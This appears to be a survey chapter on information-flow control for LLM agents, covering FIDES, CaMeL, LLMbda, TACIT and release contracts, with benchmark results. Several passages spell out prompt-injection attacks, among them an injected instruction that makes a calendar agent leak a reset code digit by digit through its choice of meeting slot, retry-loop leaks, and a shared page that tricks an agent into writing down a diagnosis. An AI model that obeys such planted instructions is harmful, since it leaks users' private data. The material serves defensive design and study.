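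{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and it may not reply to Marco on its own. That is the right result if the reply mentions the figures. But the label is the same if the reply only confirms a lunch date.

Trust labels spread in the same way, so one untrusted web page in the history makes every later tool call untrusted. Since the history keeps growing, its label can only become stricter, and a long session ends with an agent that may read anything but isn't allowed to send anything. This is label creep, and it is worse here than in ordinary programs, where an analysis can at least show that some outputs don't depend on some inputs.

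### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a planner that tries to keep the history's label low. (A planner is the part of the agent's program that decides what the model sees and which of its requests go ahead.)

Each message and tool result has a label with an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Different fields of a result can have different labels. For instance, an email's body is untrusted, but its sender's address may be trusted if the mail server has authenticated it.

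Before running a tool, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

The second rule limits who can receive the data, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction from steering the agent. Enforcing the first rule by itself gives a form of robust declassification, because the agent can then send data to new readers only when nothing untrusted has influenced the request.

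To stop labels from spreading, FIDES stores any tool result that would make the history's label stricter in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague. The model calls `read_emails`, gets back the name `#read_emails_0`, and passes that name to `send_message`. FIDES substitutes the emails just before the call. The model chose the recipient without reading the emails, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't change the recipient.

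To summarize emails for the user, FIDES sends them to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the model's answer in another variable. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't trigger a tool call. Simon Willison had earlier proposed this division of work between two models, known as the dual-LLM pattern.

Some tasks require giving the main model some information about the hidden data. If the user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the main model's next step depends on whether the email proposes one. FIDES sends that question to the quarantined model, restricts the answer to true or false, and returns it to the main model. If the answer is true, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

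### Using types to justify a release

The restriction on the answer works through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would take the output outside a given type. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

bool → a fixed list of options → string

A policy can then make exceptions for small types, such as Booleans. Letting an untrusted Boolean influence a consequential call is an endorsement, and letting a Boolean computed from secrets leave the system is a declassification. The capacity bound on leakage justifies both exceptions, because a Boolean carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction or a password.

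But a boolean type doesn't restrict which bit the agent releases or how many answers it gives. The join of two boolean types is still boolean, so fourteen yes-or-no answers, enough to find a four-digit PIN, have the same type as one. A policy that relies on types therefore needs a separate limit on how many answers the agent may release.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. Its confidentiality property is explicit secrecy, which in outline requires that

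*whenever the agent takes some sequence of steps, the same steps would have had the same public effects from any other starting data that agree on what is public.*

Explicit secrecy holds the agent's steps fixed and varies the secrets, so an agent that copies a secret into a public message violates it. The definition does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent sends a fixed public notice if a secret bank balance is above some limit and otherwise does nothing. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy because the notice's text does not depend on the balance, but anyone who receives the notice learns that the balance is above the limit. This is an implicit flow, which noninterference forbids.

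Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference, because enforcing noninterference would in practice forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret. They show that this kind of label tracking can enforce both explicit secrecy and safety properties, which are rules whose violation a monitor can detect at a particular moment, such as "make no payment from an untrusted context". Their proof assumes that the model is deterministic and does not cover leaks through timing.

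### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, both now several generations old. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without attacks. The basic planner puts every tool result directly into the history.

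| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Label creep explains most of the drop from the first row to the second. Hiding data recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where the policy already allowed most tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with checks, and 16 points more with o1.

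Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, excluding cases that Costa and colleagues found the benchmark had misjudged. With checks, no attack succeeded against either. The security therefore comes from the checks, and the hidden variables mainly keep the agent useful.

The perfect score depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer facing unknown attackers can't label fields this way. They also left constrained decoding out of the tested planner because few of the tasks needed it, so the results provide no evidence about releases based on types.

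### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and assigns it one of three confidentiality levels: `public`, `private` or `user_identity`, the last for data such as credentials and personal details. A developer sets the highest confidentiality level each sink may be exposed to, and can also block it from running in an untrusted context.

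In the bug-report example, the posting tool has the cap `public`. When the agent reads the malicious report, the history becomes untrusted. If the model follows the note and opens `.env`, the framework allows the read, but the history becomes private as well. The framework then blocks the call that would post the comment or asks the user to approve it, depending on the developer's settings. A file-writing tool that does not accept untrusted contexts would have become unavailable as soon as the agent read the report.

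The three levels are coarser than lists of readers. Two customers' personal records both count as `user_identity`, so a cap can't by itself keep one customer's data from reaching the other. Output from a tool without labels counts as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as secure by default. That is true for integrity, but the default is lenient for confidentiality because the output of a tool that reads secrets counts as public if its developer forgets to label it.

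Microsoft lists other limits. Once untrusted text enters the history, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the text. The quarantined model can answer only one query at a time, with no follow-up. Its answers always count as untrusted, so this version lacks the exceptions for small types. Microsoft mentions constrained outputs only as a future direction.

The same team has built prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding agent and for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. One sample policy allows a message to a group chat if the context is trusted or if every member of the chat may already read the content. Otherwise, the system asks the user. The first condition is robust declassification, and it has the usual weakness that, in a trusted context, the policy also allows a message that the model addressed to the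 wrong group by mistake.

### CaMeL and its leaks

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, applies the dual-LLM pattern to generated code. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task before seeing any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels on its values. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values to the program. Unlike FIDES, CaMeL also tracks the program-counter label, so it blocks sending an email inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret.

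Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two ways around this tracking. The first is Fenton's counterexample. CaMeL's interpreter raises labels only on the branch it takes, so a program can record in a public variable that a secret bank balance is above some limit. A later test of that variable counts as public, so the program can send an email that reveals whether the balance is above the limit.

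The second leak is in the code around the interpreter. When the policy blocks a program, a Python loop that doesn't track labels tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most definitions allow one such bit per run, but the loop allows as many runs as an attacker needs to extract the whole secret.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such leaks. It treats the conversation with the model as a labelled object that a program can copy, clear and continue. A program can therefore quarantine a model without any special architecture, by querying it in a fresh copy of the conversation. To close Fenton's leak, LLMbda stops any program that tries to write to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

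They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those that a model writes and runs during execution. Because models choose their output at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of different public results. It allows secrets to influence only whether a program terminates. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, and the interpreter that queries the model is the same Lean code that the theorems describe.

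Programs can make exceptions for integrity with an endorse operation. The label of an endorsed value is

(program-counter label) ⊕ ⟨requested integrity, original confidentiality⟩.

The confidentiality part of the label comes from the original value, so endorsing a secret leaves it secret. The language has no declassify operation that could lower it afterwards. The label is also joined with the program-counter label, so endorsement has no effect under untrusted control. If an attacker's text becomes code that contains an endorse command, the command runs under an untrusted program counter and its result is untrusted.

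That protection fails if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text, because code made from the text then runs as trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a marked value again, though they don't give a formal account of what this achieves.

They also show how to limit endorsement to a short list of values, such as the categories an email may fall into. The program has to endorse a copy of the value, test the copy, and use it only if it is on the list. Testing the value before endorsing it doesn't work, because testing an untrusted value makes the branch untrusted, and an endorsement inside that branch has no effect. The list must be fixed in advance, or there is no limit on how much an attacker can convey.

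### Later AgentDojo results

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda called Randori and tested it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in 2026. Randori first runs the model's program on invented data, so the model can correct it as often as necessary without receiving any information about the real accounts. It then runs the final version once on the real data, which avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop.

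With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. In the same tests, CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With so few tasks, the difference between 36 and 32 could easily be chance. Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs that included one.

Most of those runs didn't test the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program before reading untrusted data is usually enough to defeat it. The other 47 combinations test the labels better, and both successful attacks came from one of them. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever a certain file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori's program endorsed the contents, as the task required. FIDES blocks tasks of this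 kind, which is one reason it completed fewer banking tasks. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement for the two other models, these attacks could not succeed, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 for one model and from 31 to 26 for the other.

### Secrets the agent can transform but not read

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, keep secrets out of the main model's history altogether. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write its actions as programs in Scala 3, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. Secret data arrives in a wrapper type, `Classified`, with two important operations:

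- `map` applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again.
- `reveal` returns the contents, but only to code that holds a particular capability, an unforgeable value that serves as a permission. The agent doesn't have it.

The compiler accepts a function in `map` only if the function is pure, meaning it can't write files, use the network or cause any other effect. Scala's type system can check this because a function's type lists the capabilities it uses. An agent may therefore convert a secret document to capitals, but the compiler rejects a function that also saves the document to an ordinary file.

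To summarize a secret contract, the agent passes the wrapped contract to a separate, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. When the agent prints the summary, the text appears on the user's screen, but the agent receives only a row of asterisks. The system can show the user the result without declassifying it because the result never passes through the untrusted model.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with injected instructions, direct requests for secrets and users who pretended to be administrators. With `Classified`, the agent revealed no secrets in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 revealed none in 91.6%. MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them or tried to trick the agent. These trials provide more direct evidence about confidentiality than AgentDojo,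 which mainly measures whether an attacker's instruction succeeds. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one injection.

The guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing or termination, or external programs that the agent may start. It also doesn't help decide what to release. A wrapped average salary and a wrapped individual salary have the same type, so if someone with the capability reveals a number that the agent computed, the type doesn't protect against laundering.

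### Permissive propagation

Another way to need fewer releases is to find out which inputs the model actually used. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, drop the labels of inputs that made little difference. Suppose a search for New York's population returns an official page and an untrusted one, both with roughly the same figure. The method works as follows:

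1. Run the model on both pages to get an answer.
2. Measure how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the official page alone.
3. If the answer is almost as likely, discard the untrusted page and run the model again.
4. Return the new answer, with the label "trusted".

The measurement in the second step can be wrong, and an attacker can try to distort it. But the new answer comes from a model that never saw the untrusted page, so a mistake can't cause untrusted text to be labeled as trusted. A mistake can instead make the answer worse, if the discarded page was needed, or make the label stricter than necessary.

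When some documents are secret, the rerun still leaves a small leak because the choice of which documents to keep depends on the secret ones too. If the agent may send public answers but not secret ones, an observer who receives an answer can infer that the secret documents weren't needed for it. This is another implicit flow, and repeated questions could leak more.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models from 2023. On artificial questions with 14 documents each, it found exactly the right sets of documents 86% of the time. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model which documents it had used gave the right sets only 13% of the time. On pairs of news articles, the method used with the smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible. The method needs extra queries to the model, at most one for each possible label. This takes little computation with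 two labels but can take a great deal when every document has its own.

### Geometric Information Flow

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate how much influence each piece of the input has on the output. GIF stands for Geometric Information Flow. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF asks how far the probabilities of the model's next token would move if the embedding changed slightly. The score for a piece of text is

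½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ is the size of the random changes and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. If nothing the text could do in any direction moves the output, every λᵢ is zero and so is the score. In an example about a hiring agent, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's own criteria.

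A proof checked in Lean shows that the score is an upper bound on the information that the next token carries about the random change, up to an error that becomes negligible as τ shrinks. The bound applies to tiny changes to an embedding. Noninterference compares a secret with any other secret, and replacing one card number with another isn't a tiny change. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an output is independent of a secret, and the number of bits doesn't measure how much easier the secret has become to guess.

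In practice, Štorek and colleagues use the scores to rank pieces of text. They measured how well the ranking separates runs that broke a rule from runs that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the ranking averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on a privacy-leak benchmark. They then showed the top-ranked pieces to another language model, which decided whether to allow the action. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the ranking for one with 120 billion almost as well as the large model could, which helps when an agent's model is available only as a service. But the proof covers only the model whose sensitivities GIF computes, which here is the small one.

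Errors do more harm here than in permissive propagation. If GIF ranks a secret too low, the model making the decision may never receive the evidence of a leak. The output was produced with the secret in the context, and no second run without the secret replaces it before release.

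## Writing a release contract for an agent's output

An agent that uses a private calendar to answer other people's emails has to release something secret, so someone has to specify what. In an ordinary program, the specification can be a single expression that anyone can read, such as `declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)`, and a proof can show that the program reveals only the average salary. The developer of a language model can write an instruction such as "say when Alice is free, but not why she is busy", but the resulting email also depends on billions of learned parameters that nobody can review, and the same instruction may produce a different email tomorrow.

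*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a leak that involves no attacker. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals details of the appointment. A second model could check each email, but it would have to infer from the appointment's title that the matter is private, and it might also block harmless emails. Doshi and colleagues conclude that such checks make agents more reliable but provide no guarantees.

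A guarantee has to come from restrictions that ordinary code can check, on both the output and its later use. A release contract states these restrictions: what the agent may output, from which sources, to whom, for what purpose and for how long. No standard form of contract exists yet, and some published forms still depend on a model to apply them. For example, the contract in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) lists what an email should preserve, what it should generalise and what it must not add. A small model rewrites each draft to fit the contract, and another model checks the result. On 149 email tasks, 4.0% of the emails leaked a sensitive item, compared with 11.4% when a checker sent bad drafts back for repair. When the requester pressed for exact figures or raw records, the rates were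 18.8% and 28.2%. A language model also did the scoring, so these rates are approximate.

### Limiting reuse as well as content

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, propose a protocol called Minimum-Necessary Communication for agents that work in groups. Each disclosure carries a contract with six parts:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

In their main example, one agent knows when a user is available and why, and a coordinating agent needs only a meeting time.

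| Part | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Purpose | `schedule_meeting` |
| r | Recipient | The coordinating agent |
| F | Fields it may contain | `slot_feasible`, `selected_slot` |
| ℓ | Lifetime | One turn |
| φ | Onward sinks, including logs | None |
| μ | Whether memory may store it | No |

A reference monitor, trusted code through which every controlled operation must pass, compares each message with its contract. It then lets an agent forward the value only to a sink listed in φ, and checks the recipient, purpose and lifetime again whenever an agent reads the value from memory.

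An agent could try to escape these limits by paraphrasing the value and storing the paraphrase. The protocol therefore gives anything derived from a disclosure a contract that is at least as strict:

F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ

The rule works like the join of two labels, since computing with the data can only add restrictions.

The application generates a short list of candidates for the content, which might range from the full explanation to a bare receipt. The protocol discards any that break the contract or don't contain enough for the task, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. "Minimum" therefore refers only to the candidates on the list, and the protocol can't find a better one that the application left out.

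Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on MAGPIE, a benchmark in which several agents, each with private information, coordinate. They ran 200 scenarios with each of three models, for 600 runs per policy. Five automated attackers then tried to guess the protected facts, first from the public result and then also from the agents' internal messages, tool calls and memory. The table shows how much the internal data improved the accuracy of the most successful attacker.

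| Policy | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| Reference monitor only | 40.2% | 24.6 |
| Rewrite the text, with no limits on reuse | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| Always send a short receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 56.7% | 3.5 |

The fixed receipt protected privacy as well as the full protocol did, so most of the immediate protection comes from keeping the message short and regular. The contract's other parts matter after delivery. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept the released text the same and had agents attempt forbidden forwarding, logging, storage and late retrieval. These attempts succeeded 99.9% of the time with rewriting alone and 0.4% of the time with the full protocol, which still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages. The plain monitor let 0.8% of the attempts succeed, although it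 did little to limit the content. A contract therefore needs to control both content and reuse, because the two are largely separate.

Some tasks can't be done with a harmless receipt because the recipient needs something derived from the private facts. On 400 such cases, sharing everything completed 86.5% of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. The protocol reduced exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4%. A version that could pass the private computation to a trusted broker, and did so in about two out of five cases, completed 80.4% and exposed forbidden information in 1.6%.

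Another version keeps a running total of estimated risk and refuses disclosures that would exceed a budget. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased completed tasks from 42.1% to 56.7% and the attacker's gain from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Doubling it to 2.0 increased leakage but not completed tasks. The budget is measured with a calibrated risk estimate, so it limits leakage reliably only if that estimate is accurate. The results cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the five attackers tested. OCELOT, a system by Xie and Li, also sets a budget for what an observer could infer.

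### A typed value for one destination

A value covered by a contract may come from text an attacker wrote. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a coding agent that reads an error log. The agent can reasonably learn from the log which file failed. But the log's contents shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change is marked as approved, even if they include the word "approved".

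In this design, called CXI, the model may propose a file path from the log, but the proposal remains untrusted. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form, checks it against the repository, and issues a typed value called `FilePath`. This value is valid only for the `file_path` field, not for the tool, operation or approval fields. Santos-Grueiro calls the trusted code a declassifier, but it mainly performs endorsement, which means letting untrusted data influence an action.

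Before a call runs, a gate checks three things:

- Each protected field has a trusted source or a typed value issued for that field.
- The effect, such as the exact change a patch would make, is one that trusted code has authorised.
- The call itself has a permission that the gate can use up only once.

All three must refer to the same complete action, so nobody can get approval for one patch and then run another. Text copied into a comment needs no such permission, but it counts as untrusted again if another agent reads it.

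The evaluation included 720 AgentDojo episodes, with 1,739 model calls, and 400 episodes in which agents worked on code repositories. Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call among the actions the gate admitted. The coding agents safely completed 231 of their 400 tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because no authorisation covered the proposed effect, and 35 because the authorised change didn't solve the task. On AgentDojo, 199 episodes ended in safe completion, but that total combines six set-ups and doesn't show how much the gate reduces task completion.

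Checking only the names and types of fields isn't enough to protect their values. In a smaller comparison of 192 test cases, a system that did only this let untrusted text choose protected values every time, and the resulting actions ran. CXI blocked all of these and still allowed the harmless calls. In one adversarial test, models proposed unauthorised field values in 196 of 300 trials.

The absence of escapes is good evidence that the gate follows its policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is right, because the policy itself defines which actions are unauthorised. An initial audit of the policies for 24 sinks found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including approvals written in natural language and typed values with no fixed destination. Santos-Grueiro corrected them before the final audit, but anyone who writes a new contract could make similar mistakes.

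### Approval for one exact message

A person can approve a release that no general rule covers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime system for long-lived agents in which each such approval works only once and has a deadline. The approval is tied to a particular process, operation and recipient, to particular versions of the source data, and to a digest of the message, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The source keeps its secret label after the release, so the next message needs another approval. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the system treats the approval as used and doesn't automatically resend the message. Zhang doesn't claim a general noninterference theorem for the system.

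*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows how a looser approval can fail. Alice approves a reply, but the permission covers the next use of the sending tool, whatever its arguments. An injected instruction uses the tool first, which sends private data and uses up the permission, so the system then blocks Alice's reply. If the permission covers only her exact reply, the private data can't go out unless it is identical to that reply. A small leak remains in that case because the injected copy leaves earlier than the planned one would have, so an attacker who can time messages learns that the two were equal.

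The approval must also constrain any changes that later components make to the message before it is sent. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, give the example of a payment that a system approves for `alias:merchant:9`. A later component replaces the alias with a bank account number. An attacker who controls that component can insert their own account number and sign the result with a valid signature. Zheng and Yang therefore require a trusted directory to sign the link between the alias and the account. For a calendar agent, the simple precaution is to approve the organiser's full email address rather than "the organiser".

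### Data without a label

These checks depend on knowing who may read the source, but tools often don't provide that information. Doshi and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol has only minimal, optional annotations for tools. Microsoft's framework treats unlabelled output as public, which is risky when the output comes from a private source such as a calendar.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) records the label as unknown and lets the agent continue until a check needs it. Registered code called a cast then supplies a label, which may not be more permissive than a ceiling declared in advance. If the ceiling for a calendar tool is "readable by Alice and her assistant", a classifier that mistakes a hospital appointment for public information can't make it public. It could still wrongly let the assistant read an entry meant for Alice alone, because a label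 that includes the assistant is within the ceiling. If no cast applies, the check fails and the system blocks the action.

APPA can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted data. The copy must answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as a bounded number or an item from a closed list, much like the typed outputs in FIDES. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a copy controlled by an attacker can choose a false value from the list, and that even a choice from a closed list can carry a little secret information.

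### A contract for a calendar reply

Suppose an outside organiser emails Alice to propose 20 meeting times, four on each of five days. Her agent reads her calendar and replies with one of the times or a refusal. A contract that combines the published designs could look like this:

```
task:        schedule_meeting, request 118
source:      Alice's calendar, 14–18 December, readable by Alice only
value:       slot_1, slot_2, ..., slot_20 or none
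choice:      made by the agent's language model
wording:     a fixed sentence that code fills in
authority:   Alice, for this exact message
recipient:   the address Alice confirmed for the organiser
sender:      the function send_slot and no other
timing:      one reply per request, at 18:00 on the same day
total:       five replies
afterwards:  no forwarding, outside logs or agent memory
on failure:  send none
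```

Most of the clauses answer one of Sabelfeld and Sands's four questions:

| Question | Clauses | What the monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| What | source, value, wording, total, on failure | The value is on the list, and the agent has sent fewer than five replies |
| Who | authority, choice | Alice approved this message |
| Where | recipient, sender, afterwards | The message goes from `send_slot` to the confirmed address, and no other part of the system keeps or forwards it |
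| When | timing | The request is open, has had no reply, and it is 18:00 |

The `task` clause specifies why information may be released, which Sabelfeld and Sands left to a program's designers. An agent may work on many tasks with the same tools, so the purpose can change from one call to the next. The monitor can only compare task identifiers and can't determine the purpose of a call from the model's behavior. The code that opened the request should attach the identifier, because a model under attack could claim the right purpose.

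The `afterwards` clause covers only Alice's own system. Once the organiser has the reply, no monitor of hers can stop them from forwarding it.

### Counting what a reply can carry

A reply has 21 possible values, so by the capacity bound it can leak at most

log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits

about any secret, whatever the model does. Five replies have 21⁵ combinations, about 4.1 million, and can leak at most 22 bits.

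This count of 21 depends on the clauses that fix the greeting, the sending time and the response to a failed check. If the model could choose among eight greetings, a reply would have 21 × 8 = 168 possible forms and could leak 7.4 bits. Eight distinguishable sending times would have the same effect, so the reply always goes out at 18:00. If a failed check produced silence, the silence would be a 22nd outcome, so the code sends the ordinary refusal instead.

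Free text has a far larger capacity. A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a bound of

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits,

about 750 times as much as a slot. That is room for 1,000 decimal digits, or 62 complete card numbers. Ordinary prose uses only a small part of this capacity, but an attacker who controls the model can have it write something other than ordinary prose.

### The slot that encodes another secret

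Now suppose the agent's context also contains a four-digit reset code from an earlier task. The organiser is malicious and hides an instruction in the request, telling the agent to take the first digit of the code, add one, and choose the slot with that number. The organiser then asks for the other digits in the same way, in three more requests. If the code is 4071, the agent replies with slots 5, 1, 8 and 2, and the organiser subtracts one from each to recover the code.

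Every check passes. Each value is on the list, the recipient is correct, the wording is fixed, and the agent has sent only four of its five replies. Alice's approval doesn't help much either, because she sees an ordinary meeting time. The attacker could ask for an odd-numbered slot if a given bit of the code is 0 and an even-numbered one if it is 1. As long as Alice has at least one free slot of each kind, each reply gives away a bit, even if she or a program checks that she is free at the time offered.

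The release isn't robust, since an active attacker learns more than a passive one. Suppose two starting memories have the same calendar, but one has the code 4071 and the other has 9356. An organiser who sends a normal request gets the same slot in both cases, but one who adds the instruction gets slot 5 in one case and slot 10 in the other. The contract specifies who may authorise the release but doesn't limit who may influence the choice.

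Dongol uses a more lenient test, called relative security. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish secrets that they couldn't distinguish through any input to the reference agent. If Alice's agent sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injected "send your calendar" reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so relative security accepts it. Robust declassification would reject even the agent's normal plan, unless the programmer endorsed the test for a meeting request. But no genuine request makes the reference agent reveal the reset code, so hiding the code in a choice of slots fails both tests.

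One of Dongol's examples is a version of the same attack in which a plan sends 1 or 0, depending on a model's answer about an untrusted email. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes a check on its label, but an injected answer can make the choice depend on the user's private notes. A machine-checked proof in Isabelle shows that this agent leaks. The agent still satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES guarantees, because that property doesn't cover implicit flows.

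### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice

A rule that forbids the agent from sending anything after it has read untrusted text would stop the attack. It would also stop every legitimate reply, because the agent has to read the organiser's email to learn which times are offered.

The agent can instead divide the work. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the proposed times. Trusted code checks that they are 20 valid dates and times and endorses them for that one use, as CXI does with a file path. A second model receives only the list, Alice's busy periods and her preferences, and chooses from the list. Like the organiser's email, the titles and notes in the calendar must be kept from this model, since anyone who can send Alice an invitation may be able to put text there.

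In support of this approach, Dongol proves that if the filtered content never contains anything the model would treat as an instruction, the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent, for any plan and any monitor. The theorem assumes that the filter works, which is plausible when the filter enforces a strict format for dates and times. Using a model to remove instructions from free text provides no proof that the assumption holds.

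The second model also doesn't need the reset code, so the code shouldn't be in its context. Removing the code but leaving the untrusted text would protect only the code, because the organiser could still make the choice of slot reveal whether Alice has a hospital appointment.

The organiser still has one kind of influence, because the task requires them to choose which times to propose. They can use these choices to probe Alice's calendar, just as someone at a login screen can choose which passwords to try. The limit of five replies restricts how much they can learn this way.

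### Computing the choice in ordinary code

For this task, the choice doesn't need a language model at all:

```
for slot in offered:
    if free(calendar, slot) then return slot
return none
```

The contract's `choice` clause can now name this function, so a person can again read what the contract releases. The function depends on the offered times and on when Alice is free, but not on the reset code, so no instruction in the email can make the reply depend on the code. A checker for delimited release could treat the function as an escape hatch and verify that nothing else is released. The model still has to extract the times from the email, but an error or an injection at that step can change only which times are checked against the calendar.

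Reading the function also shows that an organiser who receives slot 7 learns that Alice is busy for the first six, which isn't clear from the contract's list of values. If the code instead picked a free slot at random, the organiser would learn for certain only that the chosen slot is free. The capacity bound would still be 4.4 bits, because when only one slot is free, the code would always return it.

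A function written in code is less flexible than a model. A model might infer that Alice would move a gym session for an important client, but the function needs a rule for that. For many other tasks, such as summarising a contract for the other side's lawyer, nobody can write such a function.

### Charging the full capacity

If untrusted text has to reach the model that makes the choice, it is safest to assume that each reply reveals its full 4.4 bits about the most damaging secret in the context. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the secret is. The table gives the best possible chance of guessing the secret if all its values were equally likely beforehand.

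| Secret in the agent's context | After one reply | After five replies |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no diagnosis | Certain | Certain |
| A four-digit code | 0.21% | Certain |
| A six-digit code | 0.0021% | Certain |
| A 16-digit number | About 1 in 480 trillion | About 1 in 2.4 billion |
| A 128-bit key | About 1 in 2¹²⁴ | About 1 in 2¹⁰⁶ |

A 22-bit limit protects a cryptographic key very well but doesn't protect a reset code, and if the context contains a diagnosis, even one reply could reveal too much. Counting each reply's capacity against the limit is therefore a weak defence on its own for an agent that handles personal data, where many secrets are short. It is still worth keeping alongside the other two remedies, because the bound holds even if the filter fails or the model behaves unexpectedly.

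The contract allows each organiser five replies, so ten organisers working together, or one organiser using ten addresses, could collect 50 replies and up to 220 bits. The monitor should therefore keep one total for each secret and count towards it every reply that the secret could have influenced, whoever receives it.

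## Deciding at run time whether an output may be released

Ordinary code can check a recipient's address, an expiry time, or whether a value is on a list, but it can't reliably check whether a paragraph reveals a diagnosis. A filter that searches for "bipolar disorder" would pass the sentence "Mark has started taking lithium", but many readers would guess the illness from the drug. A system that releases summaries, emails or edits to shared documents therefore needs a judgement about what the text means. A language model or a person can make that judgement, or a model can describe the text and leave the decision to ordinary code.

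### A model that answers SAFE or BLOCKED

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, start with agents that judge their own messages. In their main example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. The agent's prompt requires it to respond to any request for information by checking who is asking, asking Mark for consent, and waiting for his answer. Emily creates a shared page of "professional notes" instead of making a request, and invites the agent to fill in its section. The agent treats this as routine work and writes down the diagnosis without starting the procedure.

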